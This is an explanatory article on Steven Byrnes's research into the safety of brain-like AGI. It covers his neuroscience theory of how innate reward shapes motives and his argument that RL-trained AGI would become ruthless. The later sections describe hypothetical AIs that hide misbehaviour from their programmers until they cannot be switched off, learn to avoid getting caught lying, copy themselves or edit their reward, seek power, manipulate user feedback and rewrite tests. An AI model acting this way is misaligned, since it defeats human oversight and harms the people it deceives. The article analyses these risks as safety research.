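# Steven Byrnes's research on the safety of brain-like AGI

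## Who Steven Byrnes is and what problem he works on

Steven Byrnes is a physicist in the Boston area who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do what people and whole societies do, without human help. He studies one possible form, which he calls brain-like AGI, that would learn and think by principles similar to those of the human brain. He asks what motives such an AI would have and whether its builders could make them good. He has written about AGI safety since 2019, mostly in long posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites that carry much of the technical discussion of AI risk. His best-known work is a 15-part series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022).

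### From physics to AGI safety

According to his website, Byrnes completed a physics PhD at Berkeley in 2012, on solar cells, lasers and physical chemistry. He then spent three years as a postdoc at Harvard, working on thermodynamics and optics. In 2015 he joined Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory near Boston, where his work included atomic clocks, telescopes, satellites and brain-computer interfaces.

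Byrnes began working on AGI safety as a hobby, blogging "in little bits of time squeezed between work and kids", as he put it when he announced in March 2021 that he was going full time. He was funded by a one-year grant from Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and one of them, picked at random, decides where the whole sum goes. He planned to immerse himself in current thinking about what algorithm the brain runs and to bring what he learned to the debate about AGI. In his year-end review, *My AGI safety research* (2024), Byrnes thanks the same backers for grants in 2021 and 2022. He also thanks Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute, a California foundation that McCaleb co-founded, for supporting him since August 2022. He is now a research fellow at Astera.

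The lottery money paid for the series, which came out in 15 posts between January and May 2022. The first post defines the problem, the next six set out a theory of the brain, and the last eight apply that theory to AGI, ending with a list of open problems for anyone who wants to work on them. Some readers told Byrnes they wanted to cite the series but could not put forum posts in a bibliography, so in 2025 he released it as a PDF of about 200 pages on an academic preprint server.

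He also keeps revising it, with a large round of edits in 2024 and further rounds in January and June 2026. Many of the newer passages concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, which were much less prominent when he wrote the first version. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), his announcement of the January revision, Byrnes calls LLMs "officially off-topic" but admits that, to keep up with the times, he has to mention them in more and more places.

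### The terms he uses

Byrnes sets a high standard for AGI. His example is an AI that could write a business plan, found the company and grow it over some years to a billion dollars of annual revenue, with no human stepping in at any point. In January 2026 he judged that LLMs fell "wildly, comically short" of that. He suggests that if people were like present AI, they could manage bits of running a company, but angels would have to keep coming down to hand out tasks and hold the project together. He gives exam results little weight, since an LLM could answer every question on a very hard test and still need that kind of help. He says he neither knows nor cares exactly where the line between AGI and lesser AI falls, as nothing in his argument depends on it.

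An LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from an enormous body of text to produce more text like it. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a different way to train a system. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward, roughly as a dog learns to sit for biscuits. The reward function is the code that calculates the number. For a program learning a video game, it might be a line or two that reads the score off the screen. Byrnes holds that people also have a reward function, which evolution built into the hypothalamus and brainstem. Pain lowers the reward, and eating when hungry raises it. He traces all human desires, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to this function.

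Byrnes believes the brain runs a version of actor-critic model-based RL that nobody has yet invented in software. Suppose someone comes home hungry at nine in the evening to an empty fridge. They think of walking to the shop, remember that it closes at eight, then think of ordering a pizza and like that plan better. The model is their knowledge of how the world works, including closing times. The actor comes up with the plans, and the critic is the learned sense of how good each plan is. When the pizza arrives, the reward function scores the result, and that score updates the critic's estimate of pizza for next time. Byrnes says brain-like AGI has more in common in this respect with the programs that learned to play Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with LLMs.

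A brain also never stops learning, which is called continual learning. A new waiter knows the menu after a week and the regulars after a month. The makers of an LLM typically train it, release it and don't change its inner settings until the next version. A brain-like AGI would keep changing as it worked, so the results of a careful inspection of its motives could go out of date.

Byrnes works on technical alignment, by which he means making an AGI that has the motives its designers intended, whatever those are. He distinguishes this from safety, which means avoiding catastrophe. An AGI that sincerely wants what a would-be dictator designed it to want is aligned but very dangerous, while one with the wrong motives is safe for as long as it is sealed in a box it cannot get out of. Byrnes compares alignment to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. In *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*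 (2022), the opening post of the series, he points out that Enrico Fermi had control rods ready before he started the first nuclear chain reaction. People at Chernobyl also knew about control rods, but had an accident because they did not follow good practice. Byrnes regards the other work that safety requires as essential, but mostly leaves it to others.

### The scenario he is preparing for

Byrnes's threat model, a computer-security term for the particular way one expects things to go wrong, has hardly changed since he blogged as a hobby. He thinks the secret of human intelligence is one big, more or less uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In his view, this algorithm is different from an LLM and more powerful, and nobody today knows how it works. He thinks someone will someday reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar, and the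 world will then have AGI, followed by artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people.

While these systems are weak, their makers can easily get impressive and profitable work out of them, because they can switch off any that misbehave. After that, everyone depends on the AGIs having good motives. Byrnes expects their motives to be so bad that they will scheme to seize power and wipe out humanity, unless someone first invents techniques to prevent this.

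Byrnes calls an AGI "brain-like" if it uses the algorithmic tricks that make people intelligent, whether or not its engineers got them from neuroscience. He does not mean a scan of somebody's brain or simulated neurons. He expects engineers to leave out whatever parts of the brain they can, and notes that some people born without a cerebellum hold down jobs. He compares these engineers to the Wright brothers, who studied soaring birds but skipped the flapping and used propellers, which airships already had.

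Byrnes argues that engineers could build brain-like AGI without fully understanding the brain. He is responding to the common view that it must be a century away because brains are so complicated and still so poorly understood after so much effort. He points out that knowing how to train a neural network is far easier than knowing what every part of the trained network does, and only the first is necessary to build one. This is a good answer if the cortex runs something close to a single learning algorithm. If the cortex instead evolved many special-purpose mechanisms, there is much more to reverse-engineer, and the estimate of a century is more plausible.

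Others say that silicon cannot match the energy efficiency of neurons. Byrnes accepts that neurons are more efficient but doubts that it matters. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine that needed a thousand times as much power would use about 20 kilowatts. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $4 an hour, well under the Massachusetts minimum wage.

Byrnes mostly disagrees with people who say that neuroscientists are not trying to build AGI. In the July 2024 version of his opening post, he named some who were, including Jeff Hawkins, Randall O'Reilly and Dileep George, who was then at Google DeepMind.

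In January 2026, Byrnes estimated that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, adding that it could be more or less, "Shrug". He is more confident that it will come at all, and in 2024 he put the chance of an AGI brain-like enough to make his series very relevant at well over half. When people ask why he doesn't study LLMs, as most of his field does, he gives two answers. The one he calls diplomatic is that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so different researchers should prepare for different forms, and very few are preparing for brain-like AGI. The undiplomatic one is that he expects LLMs to level off before they become AGI.

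### How a blog post might reach the source code

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes explains how his essays on a web forum could affect the behavior of a brain-like AGI that other people may build in the 2040s. Its developers will have to choose a reward function. At first they will do what RL researchers have always done, which is to try an obvious one and see whether the results are impressive. If the system finds a way to collect reward without doing what they wanted, they will turn it off, patch the problem and try again. This works with weak systems, but Byrnes thinks it will stop working as systems approach and pass human ability, and that the failures will then be catastrophic. Developers who notice in time may search the literature for a reward function that works in the new conditions and a suitable training environment, and Byrnes wants that literature to exist by then.

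Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) starts from the premise that a team already has a powerful brain-like AGI in the laboratory. The AGI lies, cheats and hides the evidence. The programmers know this but do not know how to fix it, and they ask Byrnes what code to write. In this scenario, efforts to halt AI development have already failed, and training takes so much less computing power than most people imagine that governments would struggle to keep track of who is doing it. Other groups will have the same technology within a year or two, perhaps within months. Byrnes thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and he describes his job as telling the "doomed" plans from the "super-doomed". Nobody would have years left for basic research on reward functions, which is the argument for doing it now.

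The weak point in this route is that developers will search the safety literature only if they believe they have a safety problem. In the same post, Byrnes writes that the vast majority of the groups he would count as working toward brain-like AGI, which include his own employer, either dismiss the idea that AGI could cause extinction or think some simple plan would prevent it. He has published criticisms of several of them by name, including Hawkins, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton.

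### Astera's AGI program

Byrnes works outside the large AI companies, but Astera, the institute where he works, is also trying to build AGI. In February 2026 it hired Dileep George, the researcher Byrnes had named two years earlier, as its Head of AI. George had co-founded Vicarious, an AI company that became known for software that learned from relatively few examples to break text CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. He leads Astera's AGI division, which runs alongside a neuroscience program under Doris Tsao, the institute's chief scientist. Astera has committed more than $1 billion to the effort over the coming decade, according to *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026).

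Part of McCaleb's argument is that nearly all the commercial money goes into making one kind of system larger, which could leave the field stuck with a decent design while better ones go unexplored. He says current systems are bad at planning over long periods, learning continually from experience, learning from a few examples, and handling situations unlike any in training, all of which brains do well. Astera's web page for the program, *Neuro-AI*, adds energy efficiency, since a brain runs on as much power as a lightbulb. Byrnes could agree with most of this, which is close to his own reason for thinking that brain-like methods will win.

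McCaleb and Byrnes disagree about safety. McCaleb sees it as a reason to go ahead. He argues that nobody knows how to keep the goals of present systems in line with human values as circumstances change, and he expects the principles of biological intelligence to lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". Byrnes has argued since the first post of his series that an AGI can learn the way the brain does and still have radically nonhuman motives, and that by default it will. Its motives depend on its reward function, which is not included in a copy of the cortex's learning algorithm. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he calls the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point".

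They also differ on openness. McCaleb writes that AGI will progress better through work spread across the field than through secrecy, and Astera has a general open-science policy. Byrnes lists Astera among the groups with "a strong ideological commitment" to publishing their ideas and code promptly, "for better or worse". This is one reason he assumes that once one team has brain-like AGI, the others will be close behind.

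Byrnes writes most plainly about his employer in a footnote to that July post. Astera has a few people working on safety, himself included, "which is great!" But he writes that the colleagues who work on the AGI itself are "very much not all on the same page as me" about the danger of extinction. He refers readers to an essay from July 2024 in which he urged George, then still at Google, to accept that AGI safety needs planning well ahead. He then begs readers not to start their own brain-like AGI project in the belief that they would be the careful ones. He says many existing projects began that way, naming OpenAI, the chip company Groq and Astera, and as far as he can tell, the spread of such projects has only made matters worse. He "might (or might not)" see it differently if a great plan for alignment already existed and only needed to be carried out carefully.

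## How Byrnes thinks the brain produces motives

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which has to learn before it is useful, is mainly the cortex, the striatum (a group of structures deep in the forebrain) and the cerebellum (at the back of the skull). The steering subsystem, which works from birth, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds innate reactions such as salivating, releasing stress hormones and finding pain unpleasant. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), the second post of his series, Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, with about 80% in the cortex and striatum and about 10% in the cerebellum.

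Byrnes says that a part of the brain "learns from scratch" if it starts out sending signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and improves only through what it learns in that animal's lifetime. He compares it to a neural network with random initial settings, or an empty flash drive. Genes can still fix the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns. Even a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches would fit the definition. The lessons also need not come from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird would learn to sing it by trial and error, and a biologist would rightly call the song innate.

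Learning from scratch is also different from plasticity, which is neuroscientists' term for any lasting change in the brain. For example, mice have a hypothalamus circuit that makes them more aggressive the more fights they win. Byrnes likens this to a computer program counting up a single number. A system that learns from scratch may adjust millions of numbers, and would probably work better if it were bigger. He thinks the steering subsystem has many such counters but little or no learning from scratch.

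Some of his evidence comes from newborns. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Byrnes also believes that the cortex runs a single algorithm, in which case one patch could hardly handle vision and another language unless each had learned its job. The cerebellum provides further evidence. It has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals before passing them on. Their fine wiring looks random, so whatever receives their output would have to learn what it means. Byrnes isn't sure the wiring is random in vertebrates, though genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the equivalent cells.

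Byrnes says his confidence in the hypothesis comes mostly from years of assuming it and trying to explain facts about psychology with it. He keeps finding explanations that he likes. This is a weak test when the same person proposes and judges the explanations.

### One decision, step by step

In Byrnes's account, a thought, such as the idea of fetching a sweater when cold, arises as a pattern of activity across nearly the whole cortex. People therefore have to consider options, such as going to the gym or to a café, one at a time. Rats seem to do the same at a fork in a maze, where recordings from the hippocampus suggest that they imagine first one path and then the other.

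Thought assessors then receive the pattern as input. They are small learned predictors, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, and each predicts a single signal in the steering subsystem. One might predict goosebumps, another crying, another the stress hormone cortisol. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them. A particularly important one predicts valence, the brain's overall assessment of whether a thought is good or bad.

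The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about pain, hunger, temperature and so on, and sets the actual valence. It can let the assessor's prediction stand or override it. If the valence is clearly negative, the cortex drops the thought and comes up with another. If it is positive, the thought persists and can start to control behavior. On the stairs nothing good has happened yet, so the positive prediction stands and the person keeps walking. When the sweater goes on, warmth and soft wool trigger an override, and the assessors adjust to predict it better next time.

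The other assessors matter because the steering subsystem can use their predictions to overrule the valence guess. In one experiment, rats learned to recoil from a signal that came with a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. When the experimenters made them short of salt, the rats went eagerly to the signal, even though they had not yet tasted the water in that condition. Byrnes thinks the valence assessor still predicted something nasty, but another assessor predicted salt, which the steering subsystem of a salt-starved animal treats as good.

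Byrnes explains the learning with a toy model of digestive enzymes. A predictor estimates how much enzyme the body will need, and the steering subsystem normally produces that amount. If food arrives and there are too few enzymes, the subsystem releases more. If enzymes have been flowing for a long time and no food has come, it stops them. Both overrides correct the predictor. The rest of the time, the predictor's own latest output serves as the correct answer. The predictor therefore does best by predicting the next override as soon as there is any evidence of what it will be, even if the meal is ten minutes away.

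This is a variation on temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which each guess learns from the one after it. The textbook error is

δ = r + γV′ − V

where V is the current guess, V′ is the guess a moment later, r is any reward received in between, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts later rewards. The system then changes V by αδ, where α is the learning rate. Byrnes replaces the sum with a switch and leaves out the discounting:

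δ = R − V during an override, and δ = V′ − V otherwise

Here R is the value that the steering subsystem imposes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that putting on the sweater is worth 10, α is 0.5, and the guesses for "deciding to go" and "climbing the stairs" start at 0. On the first trip, the step from deciding to climbing produces no error, since both guesses are 0. Putting on the sweater then produces an error of 10, which raises the guess for climbing to 5. On the second trip, the error for deciding is 5 − 0, which raises its guess to 2.5, and the error for climbing is 10 − 5, which raises its guess to 7.5. After enough trips, both guesses approach 10.

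Byrnes treats value as an estimate of the next override, whereas the textbook definition is an estimate of total future reward. He prefers his version partly because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20.

In the example, credit moves back only one step per trip. With steps of 0.3 seconds, a person would need around ten million vacations before they could plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that the idea "I'm getting my sweater" stays active in the cortex from start to finish, and the assessors take that idea as input. One correction at the end raises the value of the whole plan, so it looks attractive from the outset next time. This solves the problem but leaves the hard part, forming such long-lasting ideas, to the cortex. Byrnes deliberately says little about how the cortex does this, because he would rather nobody worked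 it out until there has been much more progress on safety.

He compares the model to a real-life story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away, which happened suddenly after about 15 minutes. On Byrnes's reading, the assessors kept predicting terror until a brainstem circuit overrode them because nothing was happening, and this correction cured him. The story would also fit most other theories of how people unlearn fear. Byrnes notes that he has only run the toy model in his head, not simulated it.

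### How fixed circuits react to learned ideas

A person hears from Jun that Xiu thinks they are cute, and feels a thrill. Innate circuitry produces the thrill, but no gene can contain the concept of Xiu. According to Byrnes, everything a person knows is stored in the cortex as a web of unlabeled patterns, and the genome cannot encode in advance which neurons will come to stand for what. This is a form of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named.

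Byrnes's solution relies mostly on the assessors. The steering subsystem has crude senses, including a visual area in the brainstem called the superior colliculus, which might react to anything small that skitters. That reaction triggers fear and draws attention to the spider. An assessor learns which patterns in the cortex go with the fear, and soon the word "spider" or a cobweb in the basement is enough to trigger it. Without the shift of attention, someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared might learn to fear Taylor Swift.

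Laughter works the same way in his theory. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play, showing that an attack is not real. Byrnes proposes a circuit in the hypothalamus that triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe. In a baby, tickling or peekaboo activates it. As the child grows, assessors learn to detect slight danger and underlying safety in increasingly abstract situations, until an awkward remark at dinner can activate the same circuit. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who retells this example in the magazine Asterisk, reports that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. That would support the claim that the circuit is innate, but it would not show how people come to laugh at jokes.

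### The social circuit

Other people's feelings are harder, because the steering subsystem cannot sense them. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes could only loosely describe the sort of algorithm that might be involved. He proposed a specific circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

The process starts with innate detectors for faces, voices and the way people move, which switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person". For a fraction of a second, this signal cuts off attention to one's own bodily sensations. The part of the cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever fits the person in view, such as stress if Zoe looks stressed. An assessor that learned to recognize stress from one's own body detects this and signals the steering subsystem, where the first signal marks the feeling as somebody else's.

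The assessor must not learn during that moment, or it would soon stop responding to Zoe's stress, which does not predict stress in one's own body. Byrnes disagrees here with the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally from the way brains learn about reward and did not have to evolve specially. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that are somewhat alike, such as tofu and feta. Millidge's theory assumes fewer brain mechanisms, but it must explain why brains keep making the mistake of treating another's pain as their own despite a lifetime of correction.

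Two further settings determine how the circuit responds to Zoe's feelings. The first is whether she counts as a friend, whose pleasure feels good, or an enemy, whose pleasure feels bad. The second is arousal, which makes the effect stronger when the encounter seems important, such as one with a boss.

The same circuit also makes people want to be liked. It fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with you or says "hey", and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. Much of what the circuit rewards is therefore how other people feel about you. Byrnes began to name the four resulting rewards in follow-up posts, starting with *Social drives 1* (2025). They differ by whether the other person is a friend and whether that person's feelings are about you.

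| Reward | What feels good | Everyday behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend feels good | Compassion, helping |
| Approval | A friend feels good about me | Following norms, seeking status |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy feels bad | Enjoying a rival's bad luck |
| Provocation | An enemy feels bad because of me | Taunting, needling |

Byrnes suggests a separate circuit for the drive to be feared, which would explain why some people seek dominance as well as admiration.

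Byrnes thinks one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for approval, but that a person can still have much more of one than the other, depending on what sets the circuit off. Someone who barely reacts to a stranger across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. He guesses that thrill-seekers, who have low arousal, are like this, but he hasn't checked.

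Some findings from psychology fit Byrnes's account. USC Dornsife reports that when psychologists at the University of Southern California linked another person's joy to a reward for participants, the participants came to care more about that person, even after the rewards stopped. Byrnes similarly suggests that we gradually come to see someone who brings good things as a "friend". The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which infants' pupils shrank both when they helped someone and when they watched somebody else help, as if what mattered was that the person got help. Neither result distinguishes his proposed circuit from simpler explanations. Nor do experiments in which rats free trapped companions, but only those they are friendly with, because Byrnes admits that the rats might just find a happy squeak rewarding.

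A single friend-or-enemy setting also looks too simple. One reader pointed out to Byrnes that a soldier can pity a wounded opponent and still want to win the war. The reader also cited 1988 work by Tesser and colleagues, which found that being outdone at something you care about hurts more when the winner is someone close to you. Byrnes calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He is much more confident about the brain's division into two subsystems and about the assessors.

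### Whether justice comes from the brainstem

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* claims that all human desires come from innate reward, which is hardest to accept for the desires people are proudest of. Byrnes thinks that a hunger striker's hunger and desire for freedom both come from innate drives, which happen to conflict, although the striker may feel that the hunger comes from the body and the desire for freedom comes from reason. He asks why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. One can ask "why" again after any answer, until one reaches something that simply feels good or bad.

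He also argues that if programmers set the reward to zero in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by reinforcement, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. That is true of a system that gets all its aims from reward. But an LLM trained only to predict text has no reward function either, and it can write a decent plea for justice because people have written so many. The argument works for humans only if they don't acquire values by plain imitation in the same way.

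The evidence from rodents is more direct. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that drive aggression, and others that drive parenting and sociability, and Byrnes fully expects the same in people. These findings make innate social drives very plausible. But a mouse caring for its pups is very different from a juror's sense of fairness, and finding these cells does not rule out other sources of motivation.

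Byrnes's philosophical argument is the weakest. He says the cortex on its own only learns to predict, which gives it knowledge of what "is", and that, as David Hume held, no "ought" follows from an "is". But Hume's point is about logical deduction, and a physical process can cause a brain to want something without deducing that desire from anything.

Byrnes has a stronger example in high-functioning sociopaths, some of whom he has known well. They can plan elaborate feats and answer quiz questions about ethics correctly, but ethics doesn't motivate them. This is good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce moral motives, though it doesn't show that what sociopaths lack is innate in other people.

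The anatomy is also less clear-cut than the slogan suggests. When a reader asked whether curiosity might come from the way the cortex is organized, Byrnes answered that if a particular connection from cortex to brainstem does something important, it is "a little bit arbitrary" whether to attribute the effect to the cortex or the brainstem.

### What neuroscience supports

Marblestone makes the fullest case for the theory by anyone other than Byrnes. He was already sympathetic to it, having proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals, and he commented on drafts of the series. He cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes would predict this, because a collection of instincts needs many specialized parts,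 while a general-purpose learner can have a fairly uniform structure. But these regions also control breathing, sleep and body temperature, which might need specialized parts even if Byrnes is wrong.

Marblestone also points to Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company when reunited. The hypothalamus is part of the steering subsystem, so researchers have located at least one social motive there.

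A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices thousands of times. Dopamine neurons in its brain respond when a note comes out closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The reward therefore depends on something the bird has learned and on who is listening, as Byrnes's theory requires. Marblestone interprets these findings as a sign of something like an assessor that compares the bird's song with the memorized one.

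Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's center for learning by association. This looks like a small version of Byrnes's many assessors, each trained by its own signal, but it doesn't establish that the human amygdala works the same way. Byrnes once cited the diversity of dopamine neurons as evidence for his theory, but he deleted most of that discussion after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that one of the findings had a different explanation.

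Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". He thinks testing it properly would take huge brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and probably more than a few years.

The main opposition to the idea that the cortex starts out useless comes from people who think evolution built specialized mental modules, each with some innate content, for tasks such as language or understanding other minds. Byrnes counts the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby in this camp, along with Joshua Tenenbaum, who models thought as a kind of probabilistic program, and expects them to reject the idea. He shares their interest in what evolution did to the mind but thinks their framework is mistaken. In his view, people have many innate behaviors, but these are built into the steering subsystem, which can also push every child's cortex toward the same skills. For instance,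 the brainstem seems to draw newborns' attention to faces, and the cortex can then learn about faces from experience.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Byrnes allows any number of innate learning algorithms, so a patch of cortex specially designed to learn grammar would not contradict him. It would count against his view if a newborn did something useful that came from the cortex and did not depend on learning in the womb, but such cases are hard to establish. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, or just stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. Byrnes has also considered a compromise, in which an assessor starts life with a hardwired flinch and then improves on it by learning. He thinks nearly everything important in his series would still hold.

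## Why he expects brain-like AGI to be dangerous

If motives come from the reward function, a brain-like AGI's motives will depend on what its programmers write there, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows what to write. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, predicts that without new techniques such an AI will lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps it, and won't care who lives or dies. He bases this on what the AI can do, and agrees that it would be strange to expect it of an object picked at random, such as a dirt clod. An AI that can build companies or invent new sciences must have some way of finding the rare actions that succeed, and he argues that the obvious way makes it ruthless.

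### From reward to ruthlessness

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reinforcement learning is prone to this because the system looks for anything that raises its score, including things the programmers didn't intend. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes recalls a program called PlayFun that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Similarly, if programmers reward a system for code that passes tests, it may rewrite the tests.

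A good reward function would not remove the danger entirely. A brain-like AGI would choose plans using its critic, a learned estimate of how good a plan is, and that estimate can be wrong for a plan unlike any earlier one. The reward function usually corrects the critic soon after the AI acts, but that is too late if the AI has already copied itself onto the internet or edited its own reward function.

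Byrnes calls the programmers' habit of switching an AI off, patching it and trying again "the usual agent debugging loop". It works as long as they can see the failure and can still switch the AI off. PlayFun had no model of its programmers, but a more capable AI may realize that they will change it if they see what it is doing, and that it will then not get what it wants. Its best plan is to behave well until they can no longer stop it. More debugging can make this worse. The programmers can only punish the lies they catch, so Byrnes expects "it's bad to lie" to turn into "it's bad to get caught lying".

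This reasoning assumes that the AI has a goal about the future. Suppose the goal is for a company to be earning a billion dollars a year five years from now. The AI cannot achieve that if someone switches it off, and money, computers and copies of itself would all help. Almost any other long-term goal would give an AI the same reasons to seek power and survival, which is what instrumental convergence means. The conclusion does not follow for an AI whose goals concern only how it acts now, or for one that plans only moves on a chessboard, and Byrnes has no objection to ruthless AIs playing chess.

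Byrnes thinks that preferences about the future, which he calls consequentialist preferences, make an AI useful as well as dangerous. An agent that wants a project to succeed will look for obstacles and find ways around them. An AI without such preferences would be safer, but he doubts that it could do ambitious things by itself, and he expects researchers to keep going until they have one that can.

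He thinks an AI could also have other preferences, as people do. For example, someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts their full intelligence into it and doesn't look for loopholes. A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* objected that such preferences might not outlast the AI that holds them, since an AI that dislikes killing people itself could still build a successor without that dislike. Byrnes suggested that the AI might want the world to keep a certain property continuously, such as people staying in power, but he wasn't sure how much this would help.

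### The reward in "The Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, propose a reward function of the kind Byrnes worries about. They argue that AI should learn mainly by acting in the world and measuring the results. If a user wants to get fitter, for example, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. A neural network would combine these measurements into one number, and the user's feedback would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could correct a bad reward function this way before it did serious harm.

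The measurements are subject to Goodhart's law, since falsifying a step count may be easier than getting someone to walk more. A capable AI can also influence the feedback meant to catch this. Byrnes argues that RL turns "it's good if the human is happy" into a drive to make the human happy by any means, such as drugging them by force. An AI that expects to lose reward when someone complains has a reason to prevent the complaint. Silver and Sutton's method of correction is therefore another version of the debugging loop and fails at the same point as that loop does.

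This is a strong objection to relying on feedback alone, but it is weaker as a forecast because it assumes an AI for which manipulating the user is easier than helping. Byrnes is also extrapolating to brain-like AGI from evidence that much simpler RL agents are ruthless.

### Why well-behaved chatbots do not reassure him

In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, Byrnes (2026) exempts today's LLMs from this warning because they do not mainly choose their actions by RL or planning. They get most of their abilities from imitation learning, which he thinks also explains why they are mostly nice.

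He illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed queueing for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts would learn from watching him that people who queue get ice cream, and would join the queue if they wanted some. But watching him would not itself make them want to queue, any more than watching a waterfall would make them want to jump off a cliff. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to see people this way by default.

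An LLM starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word of human text. If the next word is "coat", it learns to output "coat" in that context. It therefore imitates human text directly, without needing a reward to make it want to. People who write kindly are seldom secretly planning to betray everyone, so an LLM that copies them probably isn't either.

Developers then use RL mainly to reward answers that people rate highly and success on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. Byrnes thinks training on ratings removes a lot of grumpy and incoherent behavior but cannot separate sincere niceness from niceness that would end in betrayal, since the two look the same. Training on checkable tasks rewards success by any means, so he expects it to make the treacherous kind of niceness more common.

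How much of an LLM's ability comes from each stage? Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, counts "bits of selection", where each doubling of the chance of success is one bit. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of solving a problem before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 90% after RL. Then:

pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

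RL: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

He also cites Yue and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models without the RL stage could generally solve the same problems as models with it if they had many more tries. But Liu and colleagues reported that year that only the RL-trained models succeeded on some tasks. Byrnes warns that such studies used open models that are now out of date. His other evidence is that the notes LLMs write while working on a problem are still mostly readable. RL usually rewards only the final answer, so if a model owed most of its ability to RL, little in that training would have kept its notes in English.

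A count of bits doesn't show which bits matter. One reader pointed out that knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up bits but is irrelevant to safety, whereas a model's goals might take up very few. Byrnes mostly agreed, and said he could not calculate how quickly RL would reduce the models' niceness. His argument explains why present LLMs mostly behave well, but does not guarantee that they still will after more RL.

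He thinks a model trained by imitation can still be misaligned. By his account, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had no RL training and was badly misaligned, but it was crazy in a very human way. *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (Byrnes, 2026) connects different kinds of misbehavior to different training methods, and a single model can show more than one kind.

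### What imitation may be unable to copy

Byrnes thinks imitation also limits what LLMs can do. *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that watches another program learn the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds. Engineers then freeze the model's internal settings, as they do with an LLM. The model might copy how the program played at some stage, but the program improved by changing its own settings, and the model would have to imitate a million rounds of that improvement with its settings frozen.

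Suppose an LLM were trained on text with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and then given the textbooks to read with its weights frozen. He makes the testable prediction that it would not be able to answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A student would spend weeks learning what a matrix is before eigenvectors made sense, but the LLM would still be a beginner when it reached them because its weights had not changed.

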